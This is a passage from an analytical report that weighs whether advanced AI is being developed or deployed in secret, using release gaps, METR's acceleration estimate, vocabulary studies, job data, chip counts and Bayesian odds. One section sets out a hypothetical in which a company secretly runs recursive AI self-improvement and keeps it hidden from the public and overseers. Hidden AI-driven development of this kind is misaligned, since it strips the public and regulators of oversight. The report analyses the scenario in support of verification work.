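Jumps in public scores also don't show whether a company had been holding back stronger models. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, above what the earlier trend predicted. That could mean Anthropic released a model it had been holding back, as a believer might say, or that it had just trained a better one. Dated internal scores would be much more useful than another public chart.

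### How research could speed up in secret

The release gap has been modest so far, but it could grow if AI takes over improving AI. In a scenario from AI Futures Project, a company trains a model that can do AI research and uses it to build a better one, which builds a better one still. The company's leaders keep this quiet because they fear a public backlash, a shutdown and faster competition. Only the leadership, security staff and a few teams know what the latest systems can do. Kokotajlo expects some people in the White House to know as well, since a company would want the president on its side if somebody leaked.

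The lead in capability is the pace of progress multiplied by the delay before release, so it can grow even if the delay stays the same:

| Delay before release | 14 ECI points a year | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 points | 5 points | 23 points |
| 4 months | 5 points | 9 points | 47 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points | 70 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 28 points | 140 points |

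The smallest lead Budwell imagined, five years of progress at the old rate, is 70 points. At ten times that rate, a company could build up this lead in six months. At twice the old rate, it would take two and a half years, during which the company could release nothing better.

Patel expects the delay to grow too. Preparing a public release would slow the research, and the income from current products would be small compared with the value of reaching superintelligence first. Each release might also anger more workers who feared for their jobs.

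Such a project might need very few people, which weakens the usual objection that it would leak. A company could move junior researchers to other teams and give their work to AI agents, which can't talk to reporters and whose memories the company can erase. Even if staff leaked at the high rate seen at AI companies in autumn 2026, a secret known to 50 people would have only about a 6% chance of coming out within a year.

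Funding would be harder to sustain, because the companies pay for their chips by selling models and raising capital, and investors want to see growth. They could keep selling older models, but competitors would eventually overtake those. Some kinds of training may also depend on having many real users. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out even if the public didn't, which would remove one of the main reasons for secrecy. These objections are much stronger against a secret that has to last three years than against one that has to last six months.

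Researchers have proposed rules to prevent a secret speed-up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would require the model to be public during that time. But forcing a release could give criminals access to a dangerous model and would help rivals catch up.

### Whether research is speeding up

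By late 2026 there was good evidence that one company's models were improving faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

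The estimate rests mainly on AECI scores, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

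METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). By mid-August, OpenAI's research division was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. These figures show that companies rely on AI for research, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes, since the agents may do some work that nobody would have bothered with before.

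Opinion shifted during 2026. In spring, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. METR had seen no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but a year of data is little evidence for such an extrapolation.

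People who believe advanced AI is being hidden can fairly point out that the public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. In a document published in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was accurate, but it made the speedup seem smaller than the private version did.

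Even so, the speed-up isn't secret. Anthropic invited METR in, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported the main finding to newspaper readers the same day. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to seem fast, although Amodei had also been calling for the whole industry to slow down.

A doubled pace makes the present release gap more important, because four months at twice the old speed equals eight months of old progress, towards the top of Kokotajlo's range. Outsiders may also find it harder to keep track, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming difficult to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies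 publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they use their computing power. If a company stopped releasing better models for a year while its research computing kept growing, those figures would show it, provided the company reported them honestly.

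## Telling gradual diffusion from hidden deployment

A gap of a few months between building a model and releasing it limits how good a company's secret AI could be, but someone could still be secretly using that AI in the economy. From inside one workplace, hidden deployment can look just like gradual diffusion, so an investigator has to compare many workplaces over several years.

| What to look at | Gradual diffusion predicts | Hidden deployment predicts |
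|---|---|---|
| Timing | Traces of AI appear after a public release, often long after | Traces appear before any public model could have left them |
| Spread across firms and sectors | Large firms and office-based industries adopt first, and managers know what they bought | The operator picks the customers, and many of them don't know they are using AI |
| Prices | Public price lists, with prices falling as competitors arrive | Work sold at human rates for enormous profits, or at rates no human staff could match |
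| Errors | The mistakes and verbal habits of public models | Few of those mistakes, or unfamiliar ones |
| Output | Modest gains, mostly in firms that report using AI | Output that a firm's staff, equipment and known software can't explain |
| Chips and power | Enough to serve the known customers | Busy chips with no known customers |

A careful operator could evade some of these tests, for example by charging ordinary prices or adding typical mistakes. Timing is the hardest to fake, because archives hold millions of documents from before the first good public models, and nobody can now change them all.

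### Why useful technologies spread slowly

Part of the suspicion comes from a mismatch between what AI can do and what it has changed. Public models settle famous mathematical problems while many offices still run as they did in 2019, and then one office changes completely in a few months, a pattern also seen with electricity.

The economic historian Paul David described the slow spread of electric motors through American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity at first just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little.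 The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But that meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still made money. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. To a worker who moved into one of the new factories, the change would have seemed sudden, even though the technology had been public for some forty years.

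Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI affects society when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. They divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go. A model that passes the bar exam may still be too unreliable for a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. The last stage can take the longest. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

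AI can be widely used and still have little effect on productivity. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of the time in the hours people use it.

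One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows how an old ability can look like a sudden release. Nearly a year after the first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply after OpenAI built GPT-5 to switch to a thinking model automatically. Many ChatGPT users must have felt that OpenAI had released something it had been holding back, but they could have selected a thinking model from a menu months earlier.

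There is a good case that AI will spread much faster than electricity did. It needs no new office wiring, and it can help write the software that connects it to a firm's records. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues studied where people use Claude and for what. Anthropic concluded that early adoption was concentrated in a few regions and tasks, as with older technologies, but was happening faster and more intensely. A survey cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that 46% of American adults who responded were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't prove that the later effects will be gradual.

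The evidence so far shows both fast and slow diffusion, since individuals have taken up AI very quickly and organisations have reorganised around it slowly. It gives little support to hidden deployment. These differences in speed explain why a powerful public technology can change some workplaces within months and have little effect on others, so neither a long delay nor a sudden arrival is a sign that anybody hid the technology.

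### What businesses report

The best regular figures on AI use by American firms come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Until October 2025 the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. A bakery that used a chatbot for its advertising could reasonably have answered no. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve note on the surveys (2026).

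Under the old question, the official rate of AI use had stayed between 3% and 9% for more than two years. Under the new one, it was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of the jump probably came from the change in wording, but a chart that joined the two series would show AI use doubling within weeks, which could be mistaken for the effect of a hidden deployment.

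AI use has since risen a little further. TechInformed reports a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that puts it at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the survey up to 9 August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, the 18% of firms that used AI in the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32% of employment, and use was much higher in knowledge-intensive industries. Gradual diffusion would produce this pattern, because big firms can afford to pay people to install and test new software, and language models are better suited to office work than to manual work such as roofing.

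Private figures are higher. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026), from Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, puts adoption at 46.6% based on what businesses pay for. Ramp's customers are probably younger and more technical than the average firm, and paying for a subscription isn't the same as using it, so the true rate for American businesses is likely closer to the Census figure.

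Firms' forecasts provide another test. The Census Bureau also asks whether a business expects to use AI within six months. In late 2025 just over 20% did, and six months later just over 21% were using it. A manager can only predict the use of a product that the firm is planning to buy, so the match suggests that AI is spreading through ordinary decisions. Forecasts were less accurate in the third quarter of 2023, when firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months and it grew by 14%. That error also fits ordinary diffusion, because people tend to underestimate how long new software takes to introduce.

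Surveys, however, miss AI use that respondents don't know about. Suppose an insurer sends its claims to an outside company that secretly processes them with AI. The insurer would honestly answer that it doesn't use AI, and the statistics would miss the hidden use. The Anthropic Economic Index has a similar limit. Its March 2026 edition drew on Claude conversations from one week in February, and its June edition tracked use down to the hour and added a survey of users. These records are detailed, but they cover how people use one company's public products. A company that also ran a secret service would leave it out.

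### Looking for AI in published writing

Word frequencies offer a way to test for AI use without relying on anyone to admit it. Language models overuse certain words, so those words suddenly become more common when many people start writing with the models. If hidden AI had been writing documents before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the words it overused should have shown a similar rise.

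Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, looked for such marks in 14.4 million abstracts (summaries of research papers) from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They borrowed their method from Covid studies that compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. For each of about 26,600 words, they used the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 to project its share in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual share.

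"Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as expected. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If nothing else had made the word popular, at least 4.5% of abstracts must have gone through a language model. Kobak and colleagues got a higher estimate by combining words. They found a gap of 11.1 points for a group of 222 rarer words and 11.0 points for a separate group of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that at least 10% of abstracts in 2024 had gone through a language model.

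They then repeated the exercise for every year from 2013. This test bears most directly on hidden deployment, because it would have picked up any word that suddenly became popular, not only ChatGPT's favourites. From 2013 to 2019, no word appeared in even one percentage point more abstracts than expected. Some rarer words did jump, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, but the reasons were plain. During the pandemic, up to 189 words a year were unusually common, nearly all of them related to its subject matter, like "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In the first half of 2024 there were 382, nearly all of them style words. Two-thirds of these style words were verbs, whereas most of the words that had jumped in earlier years were nouns.

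A newer study by some of the same researchers estimates the full amount of AI-assisted writing, not just a minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1.19 million papers. Let h be the share of papers that would contain a word if people wrote without AI, m the share of AI-assisted papers that contain it, and β the share of papers that are AI-assisted. The share of all papers containing the word, q, is then

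q = (1 − β)h + βm, which gives β = (q − h) / (m − h).

Nobody knows m, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (q − h) / (1 − h). In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so AI had helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of them. If the group of telltale words is large enough, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is a fair estimate of β. In simulations where Holzwarth and colleagues knew the true share, the method's estimate was within two percentage points of it.

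By this measure, AI had helped to write 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. The rise began in early 2023 in every part of the papers. The rates for 2025 ranged from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea, which makes sense if many researchers use AI to improve their English.

The recent figures are less certain than the date when the rise began. Holzwarth and colleagues have to assume that human vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, but people now read a great deal of AI writing and may copy its style or deliberately avoid it. Neither habit could have affected papers written before ChatGPT.

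Other kinds of writing changed at about the same time. Weixin Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a study of 687,241 complaints to a financial regulator, 537,413 company press releases, 304.3 million job advertisements and 15,919 United Nations press releases, dated from January 2022 to September 2024. Liang and colleagues measured how often words appear in human text and in text from known models, then calculated which mixture best matched the real documents. AI use surged after ChatGPT's release. By late 2024, AI-written text made up about 18% of the text in complaints, up to 24% in company press releases, nearly 14% in UN press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements.

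Liang's method needs samples of AI writing, and its results depend heavily on which samples are used. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two studies of this type estimated AI use at 35% and 18% in the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. Liang's method is also the weaker test for hidden AI, because it detects only writing that resembles the output of known models, and its data start just eleven months before ChatGPT's release. Kobak's search covers a longer period and would detect writing from a model with an entirely different style.

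### How much hidden writing could have escaped notice

A rough calculation shows how sensitive Kobak's search was. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI helped with about 31% of abstracts in 2024, when the excess for "potential" was 4.5 points. Each 1% of abstracts written with AI therefore added about 0.15 points. No word rose by as much as one point in any year from 2013 to 2019, so a model that overused some word as much as ChatGPT overused "potential" could not suddenly have started writing more than about 7% of abstracts in those years. Rarer words give a stricter limit. If 31% use made "delves" 28 times as common, 1% use would nearly have doubled its frequency, which is close to the threshold at which Kobak and colleagues counted a rare word as unusual.

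These limits are approximate because the two studies used different sets of papers. They also apply only if hidden use began suddenly. If it had grown by the same small amount every year, the researchers would have mistaken it for an ordinary trend in the language.

GPT-3 could already write a passable abstract when OpenAI opened it to developers in 2020, but its influence on scientific writing was too small to notice until ChatGPT, a free chatbot, made the technology easy to use. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this delay the gap between a method and a product.

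The studies are strong evidence that nobody was using AI to write a large share of biomedical papers before ChatGPT. The same is probably true of other published writing, although that evidence covers a much shorter period. A reasonable guess is that a record this clean would be about a tenth as likely if hidden AI had been writing published documents on a large scale as if it hadn't (a likelihood ratio of one to ten).

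But much work leaves no published text. Hidden AI could trade shares, plan deliveries, approve loans, or write reports that never leave a company. A good enough model might also write with no verbal habits. For deployments like these, the ratio is close to one. Word counts also can't show whether ChatGPT was a weakened copy of something better, as Budwell believes, because a weakened copy would leave the same traces as an ordinary product.

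Invented references offer a partial check on whether hidden AI has been used to write papers since 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues cite several studies that found a rising number of these references in scientific papers, and public chatbots are well known for producing them. An AI years ahead of those chatbots presumably wouldn't, so the papers that contain them were probably written with publicly available tools. A hidden system that doesn't make this mistake could still be helping with other papers.

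### The missing office jobs

Believers in hidden deployment got seeming support in November 2026, when Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The figure comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired these workers, rather than dismissing them.

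The 1.5 million is the difference between the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The estimate therefore depends on whether that trend can be reliably extended by almost seven years. The shortfall averages about 220,000 jobs a year, or 0.7% of white-collar employment, and a slowdown of that size from any cause would account for all of it. One possible cause is that the working-age population has stopped growing, as Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, noted in a presentation that also gave immigration policy a major role in the labour market.

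The report's researchers named two other explanations: interest rates rose, and companies that had hired far too many people during the pandemic were shrinking back to normal. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in finance, information and business services to late 2022. Interest rates had already risen steeply by then and the hiring boom was ending, so there is no need for a hidden cause. A believer could still argue that hidden AI must have been responsible, because ChatGPT had only just appeared and few firms were using it. That timing does make it hard to blame public AI for the whole decline.

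Economists disagree about how much of the problem is due to public AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. Those with the most AI-exposed degrees were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

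In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) suspect that much of the decline in junior hiring linked to AI is an effect of remote work. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners remotely, and the jobs people can do from home are mostly ones AI can help with. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025, checking whether hiring changed more in the occupations most exposed to AI and in those most exposed to remote work. Analysed separately, high exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in one calculation, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank, often to almost nothing.

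This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that their result held when they left out occupations that people can do remotely. But one study counted young people in work, while the other compared junior with senior hires and so would miss a fall in hiring at every level. More recently, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026. It found no significant rise among new graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, but some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

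Public AI has probably reduced hiring of young office workers to some extent, but nobody has settled how much. The drop in hiring doesn't help to identify hidden AI, because public AI, a secret system that did office work, and remote work would all reduce hiring in the same occupations. The drop is about as likely with hidden deployment as without it, so its likelihood ratio is close to one.

### The chips needed for a million hidden workers

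A hidden workforce would also need hardware. The following estimate is for a million AI workers, each of them an agent that does one office job. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost of running them depends mostly on how many tokens they process. No outsider knows how a secret system would work, so every input here is an assumption:

- Each agent writes 50 tokens a second while it is working, including its private reasoning.
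- For every token it writes, it reads 10 new ones, such as emails, files and search results.
- The model uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token, and each parameter takes two operations.
- An H100 runs at 20% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁴. This is half the rate assumed for training, because chips that serve users spend more time waiting for data from memory.

Each agent then processes 550 tokens a second and needs

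550 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second,

which is 0.55 of an H100. A million agents working at the same time need 550,000 H100s. At the New Carlisle price of $49,000 each, the chips and buildings would cost about $27 billion, and they would draw between 440 and 1,100 megawatts.

The operator could save money by running fewer agents around the clock. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so about 240,000 agents could work the same hours as a million people. They would need about 131,000 H100s, costing $6.4 billion. This works for tasks that can wait, such as processing forms, but not for answering customers during business hours.

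| Assumptions | H100s for a million agents at once | H100s if they work day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Small model: 20 billion parameters, 20 tokens written a second, 10 read for each | 44,000 | 10,000 |
| Medium model: 100 billion parameters, 50 tokens a second, 10 read for each | 550,000 | 131,000 |
| Large model: 500 billion parameters, 50 tokens a second, 20 read for each | 5.25 million | 1.25 million |

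The answers differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so the estimate can show only what is roughly possible. The medium case is at least consistent with Epoch AI's estimate from chip memory, which implies that a million agents would use between 0.6% and 3% of the memory shipped through 2027. The 550,000 H100s are a little under 3% of the world's total at the end of 2025. A system much better than the public's might need more chips because it uses a larger model or more reasoning, or fewer because its methods are better.

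A million hidden AI workers are therefore physically possible. In the medium case, they would need 550,000 H100s. A government acting alone would need over half of the roughly one million chips that researchers couldn't trace at the end of 2025. A large cloud company could supply them more easily, since they are only about 4% of what the five biggest owners had in total. Even replacing all 1.5 million missing office workers would take no more than 825,000 H100s, or about 200,000 if the chips ran day and night.

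A hidden AI workforce able to do the work of all 32 million white-collar employees in the United States at the same time would need nearly 18 million H100s to run the medium model, or most of the frontier chips in the world at the end of 2025. The companies were already using those chips to train and run their known models.

A small deployment wouldn't show up in economic statistics, just as it wouldn't in the chip count. A million AI workers, each as productive as the average American worker, would add about 0.6% to national output, since the country has roughly 160 million jobs. Narayanan's range for the effect of known AI use is wider than that. Levanon sees strong productivity growth, partly due to AI, and nobody could detect a hidden 0.6% within it. Ten million hidden AI workers would add about 6%, which economists would notice even if they couldn't explain it.

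Individual companies' accounts are a better place to look. If the operator charged $50,000 a year for each AI worker, a million of them would bring in $50 billion, and someone would have to report that income and attribute it to a source. The most suspicious case would be an outsourcing firm that delivered far more work than its staff could do. If a firm with 500 employees had processed as many insurance claims in 2019 as used to take 20,000 people, that would have been very hard to explain without hidden AI. In late 2026, the same firm could have done it with commercially available models.

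## Combining the evidence in two worked assessments

Most of the checks so far produced a likelihood ratio, a rough estimate of how many times more probable the evidence is if a version of the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives a probability for the whole claim, but that probability will be too extreme if one trick could defeat several checks at once.

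### How to update odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or about 1 to 50. The rule for updating them is

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio.

The observed count of the world's AI chips, for example, is about a third as likely if a secret programme the size of a leading company exists as if none does. Starting odds of 1 to 50 therefore become 1 to 150. Odds of a to b equal a probability of a/(a + b), which here is 1/151, or about 0.7%.

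The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains why, using the example of software that labels an essay "98% AI-generated". Even if we knew exactly how likely people and AI models were to produce a particular essay, we would still need to know how common AI-written essays are. Suppose an AI model is 50 times as likely as a person to produce the essay. If AI writes half of all essays, the odds that it wrote this one rise from even to 50 to 1, or 98%. If AI writes only 2% of essays, the odds start at about 1 to 50 and rise to roughly even, or about 50%.

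*Who Wrote This?* also points out that evidence brings certainty only if it would be impossible under the other explanation. A government could in principle hide a laboratory perfectly, so an unsuccessful search never completely rules one out.

### An American secret system at least a year ahead

One claim to assess is that the US government has built a general-purpose AI at least a year ahead of the companies' best models. The starting figure of 2% was for a lead of more than two years, and a one-year lead is easier to get. The F-14's early chips would roughly count as a one-year lead, which would put the chance of a state *ever* having such a lead at 2/12, or 17%. Multiplying that by the same shares of time as before (7% to 32%) gives 1% to 5%, so odds of 1 to 50 are still a reasonable starting point.

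All the ratios below are illustrative. They are judgments, and other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | | 1 to 50 |
| Chips, power and buildings | 1 to 3 | 1 to 150 |
| People, leaks and money | 1 to 2 | 1 to 300 |
| Government conduct in 2026 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 1,500 |

The ratio for chips assumes a large programme. Even with the companies' own methods, a government would need about 100,000 H100s for a lead of roughly a year over a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The ratio for people was 1 to 3 for a programme with 5,000 insiders and close to 1 for a team of 300. A programme a year ahead would probably be between those sizes, so its ratio is 1 to 2. Government conduct gets the strongest ratio because Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified systems and officials wrote openly about catching up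 with the public.

The table leaves out the agencies' disclosed AI systems, which had a ratio of 2 to 3. Those systems showed that agencies depend on companies for general models. The events of 2026 showed much the same thing, so including both would count that evidence twice.

### Correcting for checks that fail together

Odds of 1 to 1,500 are too low. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each check would be as likely to catch a programme that had escaped the other checks as one that had not. But a government programme run inside a cloud company would escape both the chip count and the search for missing researchers.

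In a hypothetical set of 100 secret programmes, 30 have a cover good enough to defeat both checks. The chip count misses those 30 and 3 of the other 70, or 33 in all. The personnel check misses the same 30 and 20 of the others, or 50 in all. These figures give the ratios in the table, about 1 to 3 for the chip count and 1 to 2 for the personnel check. About 31 programmes escape both checks, because the same 30 escape each one. If the checks were independent, only about 17 would escape both. The combined ratio is therefore about 1 to 3, hardly stronger than the chip count alone.

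Government conduct needs a correction for a similar reason. A programme that has escaped the other checks is more likely than average to be small and sealed off. Such a laboratory would have made little difference to how officials reacted to Mythos or how well they protected classified networks. A ratio of 1 to 2 is more suitable than 1 to 5. The corrected calculation is

1/50 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/300,

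or a probability of about **0.3%**. That is five times the uncorrected answer, though still low.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining independent detection methods raises the chance of finding a hidden site. A new check helps most when evading it would require a different method from evading the existing checks. Another way of counting chips would therefore add little, but a foreign government's published intelligence about an American laboratory could add a lot.

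### How much the starting odds matter

| Starting probability | Who might start there | After uncorrected ratios (1 to 30) | After corrected ratios (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Someone at the bottom of the range from past programmes | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 2% | The single figure used here | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 5% | Someone at the top of that range | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 11% | Someone who thinks AI may belong with codes and spy satellites | 0.4% | 2% |
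| 25% | Someone who expects states to lead in any military technology | 1.1% | 5% |
| 50% | Someone with no opinion either way | 3% | 14% |

With the corrected ratios, a person would have to start at about 86% to finish at 50%.

People who distrust the checks can give them less weight. With a ratio of 2 to 3 for the inputs and another of 2 to 3 for government conduct, a starting figure of 2% falls to 0.9%. Ignoring the checks altogether leaves it at 2%. Disagreement about chips or leaks therefore can't explain why some people are confident that a secret system exists. They must be starting from a much higher figure or think they have positive evidence, such as a document or a witness. Asking about their starting figure or their evidence is more useful than arguing about satellite images.

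The result for Budwell's lead of five to ten years would be even lower. Secret leads that long are rarer, and without far better methods, they would require hardware that doesn't exist.

### Why privileged access comes out nearly certain

The same steps give a very different answer for privileged access to company models. Even odds are a reasonable starting point for illustration, since agencies often buy special versions of commercial products, as the CIA did with its private Amazon cloud. The chip and personnel checks each have a ratio of 1 because this kind of access doesn't require a secret data centre or missing scientists.

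Nearly all the evidence comes from documents. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rivals, each described giving officials or selected organisations access before the public, and the June executive order set out terms for more such access. If no privileged access existed, both companies and the White House would have to be describing something imaginary. Assuming these records are 500 times as likely if the access is real as if it is not, even starting odds become 500 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%. A sceptic who started at 1 to 50 would still finish at 10 to 1, or 91%.

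The two answers are so far apart because the evidence differs in kind. Investigators looking for a secret system have to interpret an absence of evidence, and a good cover story can always explain some of that absence. For privileged access, they have announcements, customers and a legal framework to examine.

### The Beijing military complex

The second case is a suggestion about China, which is useful because it names a place. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggested that a vast military site southwest of Beijing might conceal a data centre for developing AGI. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but was giving a personal opinion.

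The argument is that the site would suit such a project. It is about ten times the size of the Pentagon, and a military headquarters gives an excuse for guards and secrecy. Some of the construction seems to be underground, where satellites can't see it. Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Training works best when all the chips are in one place, because they constantly exchange data. But Webster acknowledged that a preliminary, non-specialist review had found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities, and accepted that the site is probably a command centre.

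The reporting behind the post was about a bunker. The Financial Times published it on 30 January 2025, citing American officials, according to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*. Global Construction Review's *China building ‘doomsday fortress’ 10 times bigger than Pentagon* describes satellite pictures of a construction site covering 6 square kilometres, with more than 100 cranes. A former US intelligence official expected the new complex to replace China's main secure command centre in the Western Hills, which dates from the Cold War. Pike's *Yuquan Shan Mountain* had listed that older underground facility by 2000, so the new site has a plausible purpose unrelated to AI.

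UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing* includes some doubts about the bunker. Rennie Babiarz, a former image analyst for the US government, saw what might be several underground facilities joined by passages, but wanted more data. Some experts questioned whether the ground was suitable for bunkers, and the Taiwanese researcher Hsu Yen-chi thought the site could be an administrative complex or a training centre. None of the people quoted in these accounts mentioned AI, which Webster seems to have added.

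Webster's comparison of sizes is misleading. The post compares the complex's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for a data centre that Meta planned in Louisiana, but 92 acres is roughly the floor area of Meta's buildings, and the land around them covers 2,250 acres. Size is also poor evidence that a site holds a large AI cluster. If 10,000 H100s fit into 2,000 square metres, 100,000 would take up about 0.3% of the Beijing site, so almost any large military base would have room for them.

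Power use and heat are better evidence of a secret data centre than signs of digging. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some ways of detecting underground construction can't by themselves tell a data centre from anything else. It puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. A state might generate that much secretly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, but it would still have to get rid of the heat. Releasing 130 megawatts into a lake of one square kilometre would add 130 watts per square metre, not far below the average it gets from the sun. Infrared images would probably show the difference, especially in winter.

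### China's chips, contracts and AI institutes

China has enough chips for a secret project of moderate size, but a very large one would take a big share of the national supply. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies around 2 million altogether.

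ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total. One analyst added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western computing and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. They didn't share their numbers until both had finished, which makes their agreement stronger evidence, although both could still be wrong.

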